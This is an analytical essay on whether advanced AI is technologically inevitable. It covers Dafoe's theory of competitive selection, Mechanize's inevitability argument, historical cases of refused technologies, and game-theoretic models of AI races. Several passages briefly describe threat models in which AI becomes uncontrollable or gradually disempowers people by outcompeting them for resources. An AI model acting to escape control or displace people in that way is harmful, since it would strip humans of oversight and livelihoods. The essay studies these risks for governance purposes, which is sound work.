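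Weaker competition may do harm, because a society that no rival can punish for its mistakes may keep making them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might slowly lose their influence to AI, reports the economist Robin Hanson's argument that cultures can drift in harmful directions when there is little selection for those that serve people well. The paper describes the possible damage as catastrophic.

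Even strong competition may leave societies with several good options. In *Institutional selection in international relations*, the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt (1994) argues that sovereign territorial states had advantages over their competitors, partly because they combined a more rational economy, including standard weights and measures, with a greater capacity for war. Dafoe's theory predicts this kind of convergence. But the Republic of Venice, a city-state, lasted until 1797. Anyone comparing the two forms of government in 1500 could reasonably have concluded that both worked.

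### Did the fittest technology win?

A theory of selection is empty if its only evidence that a technology was the fittest is that it survived, so its supporters need to say beforehand which technologies confer power. Milner and Solstad made a modest attempt at this. They reasoned that televisions and cash machines would be of little use against a foreign threat, and when they removed these from their twenty technologies, the effect of the index became about 20 percent stronger. The theory could have failed this test, so the result gives it some support, but the test removed only two technologies.

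A technology can also win through luck. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) describes "hardware lotteries", in which an idea succeeds because suitable equipment happens to exist. Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, benefited from graphics chips developed for video games. The paper also cites a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology, even when society would be better off if some of them worked on an alternative.

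Leaders can also misjudge what will make them powerful, so vicarious selection is only as reliable as their forecasts. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative, and that military historians can make the same assumption. If several governments buy the same useless weapon because each expects it to be decisive, a historian might mistake this for convergence on the best design.

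Cooperation also complicates the theory, because it is a source of power. An army whose soldiers won't help one another is likely to lose, and so is a state without allies. Competition between groups can therefore favour honesty and trust within them. In *Ultrasociety*, Turchin argues that war made humans unusually cooperative.

Rivals can also cooperate to stop a technology from spreading. Milner and Solstad mention that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons confer power, so a simple version of the theory would predict that every country that could afford them would have them. Dafoe can rightly reply that the two strongest competitors were protecting their lead. But this means powerful states can sometimes decide which technologies other countries may use, and the outcome then depends on politics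 as well as on which technology is most effective.

### What Dafoe expects of AI

By the time he gave the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Employees of frontier developers have an interest in believing that AI would have arrived anyway, though Dafoe had published the theory ten years earlier.

He argued that each breakthrough in AI comes within a fairly narrow window. Researchers knew the basic method for training neural networks long before it became useful, because computing power was too expensive. Once computing power was cheap, any doctoral student could try the method, so somebody would soon have discovered how well it worked. This seems right about the timing, but it takes for granted the cheap computing that chip makers had to spend heavily for decades to provide.

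Dafoe also expects general AI systems to "win out" over specialised ones, because what a model learns from one subject helps it with others. The same language model has often been the best at both poetry and history, so customers have less reason to buy two. He admits this might not last, because a model for writing code needs little knowledge of history, and developers may eventually remove most of it to make the model smaller and cheaper.

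His prediction is less specific than it sounds, because he regards artificial general intelligence as a huge range of possible systems. One might be brilliant at materials science and bad at negotiation, and another the reverse. He thinks the order in which these abilities develop matters a great deal, and would like AI systems to become good at cooperation early. So even if competition makes some form of general AI very likely, people may still have important choices about which form it takes.

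One way to use those choices is to develop safety technologies ahead of the dangers. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which somebody could have invented before the car. He supports this approach but thinks it is difficult, because people must find two workable paths and predict where each will lead. The work may also make little difference if companies would have done it anyway. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Dafoe suggested that without them, companies might have developed it about two years later, because they needed it to make their products useful. He therefore recommends working on problems that companies won't have a commercial reason to solve in time.

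He puts more hope in agreements between countries. He argued that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could use AI only where this was safe, even without fully solving the technical problem of making AI do what people intend. This follows from his theory. If competition forces countries to adopt a technology, an agreement that ends the competition would let them decline it.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) raises a more basic objection to racing: general AI may be uncontrollable and may not give power to the state that builds it. If so, it lacks the advantage that is supposed to make it spread. But governments act before they know the result, so they could still race to build something that would weaken them all. Selection might eventually work against states that make this mistake, but that would help little if every major power had made it.

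### Power and human need

Dafoe's theory predicts that technologies will spread if they make societies powerful, whether or not they are good for the people in them. Sweden's railways were useful for defence and also good for people, since they cut the cost of moving freight by more than half. Milner and Solstad assume this kind of case in their model, where consumers always want the new technology and the foreign threat helps them get it.

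Farming is the best-known example of a technology that may have spread through competition even though it made most lives worse. Dafoe thinks that the health and welfare of the typical person probably fell after the agricultural revolution and stayed lower for much of the period before the Industrial Revolution. But farming can feed far more people from the same land than hunting and gathering can, so a large population of poorly nourished farmers could take land from a smaller number of healthier people.

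Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the theory to governments in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). They argued that in a competitive world, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". An invention that looks beneficial could make people worse off by making unequal societies more competitive. For example, a ruler who needs millions of literate workers and willing soldiers has a reason to pay for schools and listen to complaints. A technology that replaced those workers and soldiers would remove that reason, and a rival who still paid for schools might be at a disadvantage.

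Competition between companies works differently because companies have to find customers. This pushes them to develop what people will buy, which isn't necessarily what people need. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how competitive pressure can lead to "survival of the most addictive". A company with an addictive product may beat one with a more useful product, even if both companies' customers would prefer the useful one.

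On this theory, the benefits most likely to survive competition are those that make a society stronger, such as healthy workers, and those that take few resources to provide. AI could change which benefits these are. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2018), who considered what might happen if AI replaced human labour and multiplied quickly. AI systems could then compete with people for resources until people could no longer afford basic necessities, and people might be too weak to defend their property. This could happen even while the economy was growing rapidly.

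## Have societies refused technologies that promised an advantage?

If competition forces powerful technologies on everyone, refusals should be rare and brief. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human work, think history has roughly followed this pattern. *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. It argues that people can put barriers in the stream's way by banning some technologies and promoting others, but the water still reaches the valley floor.

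### The case for inevitability

Like Heilbroner, they begin with a fixed order of inventions, which they think people discover rather than create. As evidence, they cite simultaneous inventions and the similarities between Spain and the Aztec empire, whose peoples had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, he found irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Their modern example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power for such a model had existed only since about 2020.

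Incentives then determine which of the possible technologies people use. A country can do without nuclear energy because coal and gas do much the same job at a similar price. Barnett and colleagues therefore think nuclear weapons are a better test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit them. They argue that bans on such technologies fail or only delay their spread. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, and within five years encryption software had spread around the world.

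Mechanize's founders also think AI that can do a whole job has no substitute. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that companies that replace their workers will beat companies that only help them, and that countries that refuse full automation will fall far behind. On this view, the founders' only real choice was whether to hasten it or wait for others to bring it about. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. Those engineers would be harder to recruit if they thought their work helped decide whether other people kept their jobs.

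*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on how AI might be slowed, argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation, because a country that copies a technology has the designs and can see the benefits. The failed bans it discusses all concern technologies that already existed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today, so efforts to control them have not clearly failed either. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. However, Japan and West Germany had American protection as a substitute for their own bombs, and no state with a nuclear-armed rival has given up bombs that it built itself.

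Better evidence comes from technologies that people could have had but went without. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has a longer list. His *Paths Untaken* (2022), on Verfassungsblog, describes technologies that people delayed or abandoned even though many at the time thought them inevitable. Maas had about 160 candidate cases but said many needed much more analysis. Some of these technologies probably didn't work well enough for anyone to need to refuse them.

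### Human cloning

Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Many people expected cloned babies to follow. The likely customers were infertile couples and parents who had lost a child, and a clinic could have charged them a great deal.

Governments acted quickly against human cloning. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in 1998, and Britain banned it in 2001. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. The United States has no federal ban, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that nobody may attempt human cloning without FDA permission.

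The danger to the child probably deterred doctors at least as much as the law did. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals die before birth or soon after it. But these obstacles may not be permanent, since Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys by a similar method.

Thirty years after Dolly the sheep, nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. In 2002, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement said it had produced a cloned girl, but it never offered evidence. A secret clone is possible, because nobody could recognise one by sight. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did break a related norm. He announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

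Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a real exception, but think it is too early to count it as one, because a country would wait decades for any advantage even if the technique worked perfectly. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses cloning as evidence that societies can refuse a technology, because many countries have barely pursued it even though they never explicitly coordinated. Both points seem right. A government that cloned its best physicists would have to wait about twenty years to learn whether the clones would take up physics. Cloning therefore shows that many countries can refuse a technology without a worldwide treaty, but not that they would do so if the gains came next year.

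### Biological weapons

The United States had a large biological weapons programme until November 1969, when President Nixon renounced it without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. His advisers doubted that the weapons were worth having. Germs act slowly, and the wind can carry them back to the army that released them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so a cheap way to kill a city's population would mostly help its weaker enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but set up no system of inspections.

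The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet planners hoped to gain a weapon that their enemy had given up, though some seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

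One of the treaty's two most important parties therefore ignored it for about twenty years. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* names the Soviet programme as its best example of a government secretly doing something that people widely condemn. The Soviet programme did not force the United States to restart its own, although a simple theory of competition would predict that it would. American officials suspected a violation after Sverdlovsk but didn't know its scale, and they could rely on nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

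### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities ordered many nuclear reactors in the 1960s. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), an AI Impacts case study by Jeffrey Heninger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission repeatedly tightened its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. The country has completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

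Heninger estimates what the United States gave up. If nuclear plants replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, and different rules made nuclear power $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour, the country would save $16 billion a year. Replacing coal would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year, because air pollution from coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour. Replacing gas instead would save hardly any money directly and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. The lower figures are probably more relevant now, because coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 percent in 2010 to 20 percent in 2022.

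A utility could have kept some of the $16 billion, but nobody would have paid it for the cleaner air, so it had less reason to build than the country did. Some utilities would have cancelled reactors whatever the regulations, because growth in electricity use slowed sharply after 1973, as Hirsh and Sovacool's history of the utilities shows. Heninger is unsure whether the regulators meant to stop construction or merely had no incentive to keep it affordable.

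Other countries made different choices about nuclear power. France, which has little oil, built more reactors after the 1973 oil crisis and gets about 70 percent of its electricity from them. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all its plants by 1990. No company evaded the rules by building a secret plant, and probably none could have.

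The American refusal is weakening after nearly fifty years. AP's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) reports that the federal government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three plants, in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa. The plants had closed largely because buyers considered their electricity too expensive. Two of them now have contracts to power data centres.

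### Supersonic airliners

In June 1963, a day after Pan American took options on Concorde, President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop its own supersonic airliner. Boeing won the contract. The company, its workers and travellers who wanted faster flights stood to gain, and supporters warned that Europe and the Soviet Union would otherwise take the market.

The aircraft's main drawback was that everyone beneath it would hear a sonic boom. In 1964 the government tested how the public would react by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, causing about eight booms a day. Roughly a quarter of the residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. Environmental groups campaigned against the airliner, and several economists doubted that it would ever be profitable. Congress stopped the funding in March 1971. Two years later, the Federal Aviation Administration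 banned civil supersonic flight over land.

The United States gave up on building a supersonic airliner and left the market to its rivals, but that market turned out to be small. Only the British and French national airlines bought Concorde, and they retired it in 2003. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for about seven months. Boeing did far better with the slower 747.

An airline could not have secretly broken the American ban on civilian supersonic flight over land, because people below would have heard the sonic boom. The ban stood for more than fifty years before President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal it in June 2025. Air forces kept their supersonic fighters throughout, because slower aircraft could not do the same job. Barnett and colleagues would expect this pattern.

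### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

In *No True Scotland*, Maas defends the use of old cases against the objection that they have little to do with modern technology, arguing that nobody has found a good rule for deciding which societies were technological enough to count. Cahokia, for example, was a complex and powerful North American society that had no writing. The case in Maas's collection most relevant to competition is Japan's restriction of firearms, which Dafoe also uses.

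Portuguese traders brought muskets to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making large numbers of them for rival warlords. The Tokugawa family won the civil wars and ruled as shoguns from 1603. After that, lords who might want to overthrow the shoguns had the most to gain from better guns. The shoguns restricted gunmaking and gun ownership, and they ordered few guns themselves because they had few wars to fight. Japanese firearms changed little for more than two centuries.

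Japan stopped competing to make better guns, but it did not give them up entirely. Lords kept muskets in their armouries, farmers used them to drive animals away from their crops, and rebels fought with them at Shimabara in 1637. After the American steamships arrived, Japan's rulers began buying and making modern weapons again. The case fits the theory of selection by competition quite well, because the shoguns could neglect guns only after defeating their rivals at home and while no foreign power threatened them.

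### Do these refusals count?

A defender of Mechanize can explain all five cases. Airlines had slower jets, utilities had coal, nuclear powers had a better deterrent than anthrax, cloning promised little and the shoguns had no serious enemies. These explanations are plausible, but Luke Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that explanations of this kind can never be proved wrong. Barnett and colleagues first claim that technologies appear almost as soon as they become possible, but later limit the claim to technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. They can then call a technology's advantage decisive if people develop it early and small if people leave it alone. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI for individual users, so he has a commercial interest on the other side.

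Like Dafoe's theory, the claim should be tested against the advantage people expected beforehand. By that standard, some of the refusals look more impressive. In the 1960s, four governments thought supersonic airliners promising enough to spend public money on, and Congress could not have known that Concorde would sell so badly. Expectations can also vary widely. American officials thought biological weapons offered little gain, while Soviet officials thought them worth a vast secret programme.

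People can also create substitutes. Drago points out that governments subsidised wind and solar power when they were too expensive to compete, and that this helped make them cheap. Those subsidies are part of the reason countries now have an alternative to coal. This is evidence that people can influence which technologies develop first, but not that they can refuse one, because the world still burns a great deal of coal.

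The wheel is a harder case for Mechanize's argument. Barnett and colleagues list it among the inventions that separate civilisations reached independently. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but had no carts, even though one Maya road ran almost straight for more than sixty miles. Historians often attribute the absence of carts to the lack of large domestic animals. Drago replies that people could have used wheelbarrows or handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but made them carry loads on their backs. The animals probably mattered more than Drago allows, since a llama is much weaker than an ox. But a wheelbarrow needs no animal and would have been useful to Maya road builders.

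Grace argues more generally that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930, and nobody was trying to hold penicillin back. If people can neglect something so valuable for eleven years by accident, they can presumably hold back other technologies on purpose.

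Drago also argues that Mechanize wouldn't need to recruit anyone if full automation were inevitable. This is less convincing, because a businessman may be sure that somebody will build a railway and still want to build it first. Drago's account of AI's history is better evidence. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no financial return, and Google published the design behind modern language models when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. These decisions sped up AI development, although Barnett and colleagues could say that somebody else would have made the same advances a few years later.

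Another objection is that one person can change the course of history. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he and his superiors had believed the report, a nuclear war might have followed. This is a good reason to doubt that the future of civilisation is fixed. But it is weaker evidence that the order of inventions could have been different, because Petrov's decision may have saved the world's laboratories without affecting what their scientists would discover next.

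### When does restraint hold?

Restraint seems to be easier when outsiders can see violations, when few people can produce the technology, when its gains are modest, and when there are good alternatives.

| Case | Could outsiders see violations? | Few producers? | Gains to those who proceeded | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Not easily | No, many clinics might have tried | Small and slow | Other fertility treatments |
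| Biological weapons | Not easily | Fairly few states had large programmes | Doubtful for nuclear powers | Nuclear weapons |
| US nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Large, but spread over many people | Coal and gas |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Slower jets |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | An army, but not a single gun | Yes, the shoguns controlled gunmaking | Small in peacetime | Existing muskets, swords and bows |

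The only large-scale evasion was the Soviet weapons programme, which the government could disguise as medical research. Cloning would also be easy to hide, yet apparently nobody has done it, probably because few people want a clone enough to take the risk. So visibility seems to matter most when somebody powerful has a strong reason to cheat. These five cases can't establish a rule, especially since they are among the better-known ones.

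Social norms can also hold back a technology with very large potential gains. AI Impacts' study of geoengineering (2023) estimates that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would have a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and worldwide benefits about a thousand times greater by the middle of the century. The estimate is very uncertain, partly because opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented much of the research that might show whether the method is safe. But such a norm can weaken quickly. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo.

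### How does AI compare?

AI development is only partly *visible*. A company can't easily hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, so outsiders can see where a frontier model might be in training. But they can't see what the chips are doing. As AI Impacts notes, a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to the companies' records or some way of monitoring the chips.

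The *number of producers* is small at the frontier and even smaller further up the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. This concentration gives governments a few places where they could enforce a limit, but it helps much less with models that companies have already released.

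The *gains* are the factor least favorable to refusing AI. AI Impacts expects companies to capture AI's value more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that politicians will be less willing to support strict rules because a developer can train and release a system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. A military advantage might come quickly too. Grace points out that nobody would need a treaty to refuse an AI they expected to destroy them, but that helps only if its makers believe in the danger.

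Whether AI has *alternatives* depends on what people want from it. A hospital that wants better drugs may be satisfied with a specialised system, such as the protein-prediction program AlphaFold. Drago wants developers to build many such tools, along with AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. But a company that wants to run without staff would not regard an assistant as a substitute, and neither would a government that wants the most capable general system in the world.

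A ban on all AI would therefore have much less in its favour than the ban on supersonic flight over land. A limit on one especially dangerous kind of system looks more achievable, because most users would lose little. Even so, a ban might need unusually high compliance to work. AI Impacts observes that the risks of nuclear power grow roughly with the number of plants, so American restraint reduced the danger in America regardless of what France did. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, one country's refusal would not protect anyone from a system built in another country.

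### What can a delay change?

Barnett and colleagues write that bans "will only delay the inevitable", but the history of nuclear power suggests that delay matters. While new reactors were hard to build in the United States, power stations burned coal that might otherwise have stayed in the ground. The smoke killed people, and restarting three nuclear plants in 2026 can't reverse that harm.

The delay also kept nuclear power expensive. Until about 1970, according to AI Impacts, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost of building reactors by a steady fraction. Builders then had fewer chances to learn, so costs stayed high and discouraged new orders. Meanwhile, solar and wind power became cheaper as their builders gained experience. A delayed technology may therefore face stronger competitors and never be used as widely as it would have been without the delay.

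A short delay can be useful if people know what they want to do with it. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following year and agreed on precautions, such as using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The work then resumed with those safeguards, so a pause of less than a year changed how scientists handled the technology without ending its development.

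The same could be true of AI. Suppose developers will be able to build a dangerous system in eight years, but need ten to learn how to control it. A delay of more than two years would put the solution first, provided that work on control continued in the meantime. Grace suggests other ways a delay could help. Relations between countries may improve, and public opinion can change within weeks, as it did about Covid in February 2020. An extra year also gives the world eight billion person-years, and people would need to spend only a tiny part of that time on the problem.

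In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize, Keller accepts much of technological determinism but thinks the route still matters. Keller argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire eventually, but that its colonies reached independence in very different ways. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, whereas the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Full automation might likewise arrive before or after governments have found a way to support people who can't earn a living. This should concern Mechanize too. Drago quotes Barnett's estimate from earlier in 2025 of a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within twenty years.

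People can also die because a technology is delayed. Keller worries about children who would die waiting for treatments that AI could have found, and about people whom human drivers will kill before self-driving cars take over. Grace, who favours considering a slowdown, gives an example of the harm caution can do. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s until the 2000s, while strep A infections were killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved, because researchers could not run the trials.

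## What do mathematical models of an AI race predict?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. To model a race, a game theorist writes down what each developer can do and how much it values each outcome. The theorist then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing its own choice alone. The conclusions follow from the assumptions, so most disputes about these models are over whether real developers have the options and values assumed in the models.

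### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think that nobody can risk stopping usually have the *prisoner's dilemma* in mind. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. The *stag hunt* gives more reason for hope. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other will, and to hunt rabbits otherwise.

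*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows that the same race can be either game. Two developers each decide whether to build superintelligence. If only one builds it, that developer wins, and if both try, each has an even chance of winning. There is also some risk that the winner's system causes a disaster for everyone. Suppose winning safely is worth 1 to a developer, losing to a safe winner −1, a disaster −9, and neither developer building 0.

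With a 5 percent risk of disaster, building alone is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9), or 0.5. The other payoffs are calculated the same way. Each cell lists the first developer's payoff, then the second's.

| 5 percent risk | Second pauses | Second builds |
|---|---|---|
| **First pauses** | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| **First builds** | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer gets more by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if both had paused. With a 20 percent risk, the race becomes a stag hunt.

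| 20 percent risk | Second pauses | Second builds |
|---|---|---|
| **First pauses** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| **First builds** | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

Now neither developer wants to build if the other pauses. The game is therefore a stag hunt, in which each developer's first choice is that nobody builds, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would most like to build alone. The change happens when the risk of disaster passes W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a disaster. Here that is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1 percent.

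A stag hunt doesn't guarantee a pause, because a developer that expects the other to build should build too. In the second table, a developer should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. According to the essay, how bad losing is doesn't affect which game the developers are in, but it does affect how much they need to trust each other to pause. If losing were worth −5 instead of −1, the threshold would rise from 44 to 71 percent.

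The developers also have to roughly agree on the risk. If one puts it at 5 percent and the other at 20, the first will build regardless, and the second will build because the first does. If losing is only slightly bad, there may be no dilemma. For example, if losing is valued at −0.2 and the risk is 2 percent, each developer expects 0.21 from a race and 0 from a pause, so both would rather race.

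In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a different choice, in which each of two countries can develop AGI at a normal pace or hurry and take less care. They assume that exactly one country will succeed, so the two can't both pause. They find that countries will hurry if the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of haste. If the perceived risks outweigh the advantage, countries may still hurry, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

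### Racing to the precipice

In these games a developer chooses only whether to build, but real developers also choose how careful to be. The best-known model of an AI race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), centres on that choice.

Each team in the model has a *capability*, which it can't change, and chooses a level of *safety* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety is its chance of success, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which ranges from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

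Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.7 and 0.5, and both have an enmity of 0.5, so each values its own success at 1 and the other's at 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.1. The rival can beat that with a safety of just under 0.4, which gives it almost a 40 percent chance of success, worth almost 0.4 on average. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader has a 60 percent chance of success, which is worth 0.3 to the rival on average. So the rival cuts its safety and takes the lead, and the leader has to respond.

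The leader is secure at a safety of 0.4. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it, while holding back is worth 0.2. In general, if the leader's safety is s, its lead is d and enmity is e, overtaking is worth about s − d to the rival and holding back is worth (1 − e)s. The rival does better by overtaking only if s is greater than d/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at d/e, or at 1 if d/e is more than 1. A lead of 0.2 gives the following results.

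| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The more capable team always wins, so the rival never builds anything. All of the danger comes from the safety precautions the leader gives up to keep the rival from catching up.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when the teams' capabilities are random. The next table applies their reasoning to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

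| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams, and also when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether cutting safety would decide whether it wins. If it learns that a rival is close behind, it knows that even a small cut in safety will matter a great deal to the outcome.

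Both results have exceptions. Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability, because only the weak ones then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With capabilities between 0 and 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent. When enmity is low and the range of capabilities is narrow, the risk can also be lower if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

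In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is no longer true, since companies can test one another's models as soon as they come out.

### What does luck change?

The highest score always wins in Armstrong's model, but research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add a number m for how *decisive* the race is. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

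e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 rather than enmity. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 73 percent of the time if m is 5, and 98 percent of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Armstrong's d/e, so the two models agree where they overlap.

Luck usually makes the race safer, because a state has less reason to give up safety for a higher score if the score may not decide the result. Luck also changes the finding about information. Learning a rival's capability can show a state that the two are close, which encourages recklessness, or that they are far apart, which lets both relax. In one example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and less dangerous below that. Armstrong's warning about information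 therefore applies mainly to races in which small leads decide the winner.

The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's work, and not just the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, because part of the risk depends on the other state's precautions.

The historical evidence is weaker than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940. By 1942, American scientists could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately, and the government spent far more on speed. That fits the prediction about decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which could also explain the spending. Their table also lists South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a race with a small gap, although South Africa built six bombs when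 the superpowers had tens of thousands.

### When better safety brings more danger

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait and learn, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once. In each period, a state can hold back, use a modest version of a technology that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. States that wait may learn enough to make the technology completely safe, but a rival may use it first.

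Stafford and colleagues use this to examine what happens if the most powerful version becomes safer. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the modest version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the most powerful version carries a 22 percent risk, both states wait, and they use the modest version only if the laggard catches up. The overall chance of a disaster is then about 4 percent. If safety research cuts the 22 percent to 16 percent, both states use their most powerful versions at once, and the overall chance rises to about 17 percent. A further cut to 8 percent lowers the overall chance to about 9 percent.

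Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*, and it happens only if states were holding back. If their enmity is high enough that they are already using the most dangerous version, any improvement in its safety lowers the risk. The paper's example is autonomous weapons. Armies have held back from fully autonomous weapons partly for fear of terrible mistakes, so a modest safety improvement might persuade them to use weapons that are still quite dangerous.

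The effect may be smaller for AI companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that already race hard. If the companies kept the same pace, more productive safety research would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent. In the model they speed up in response, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit, so the chance falls only to 66 percent.

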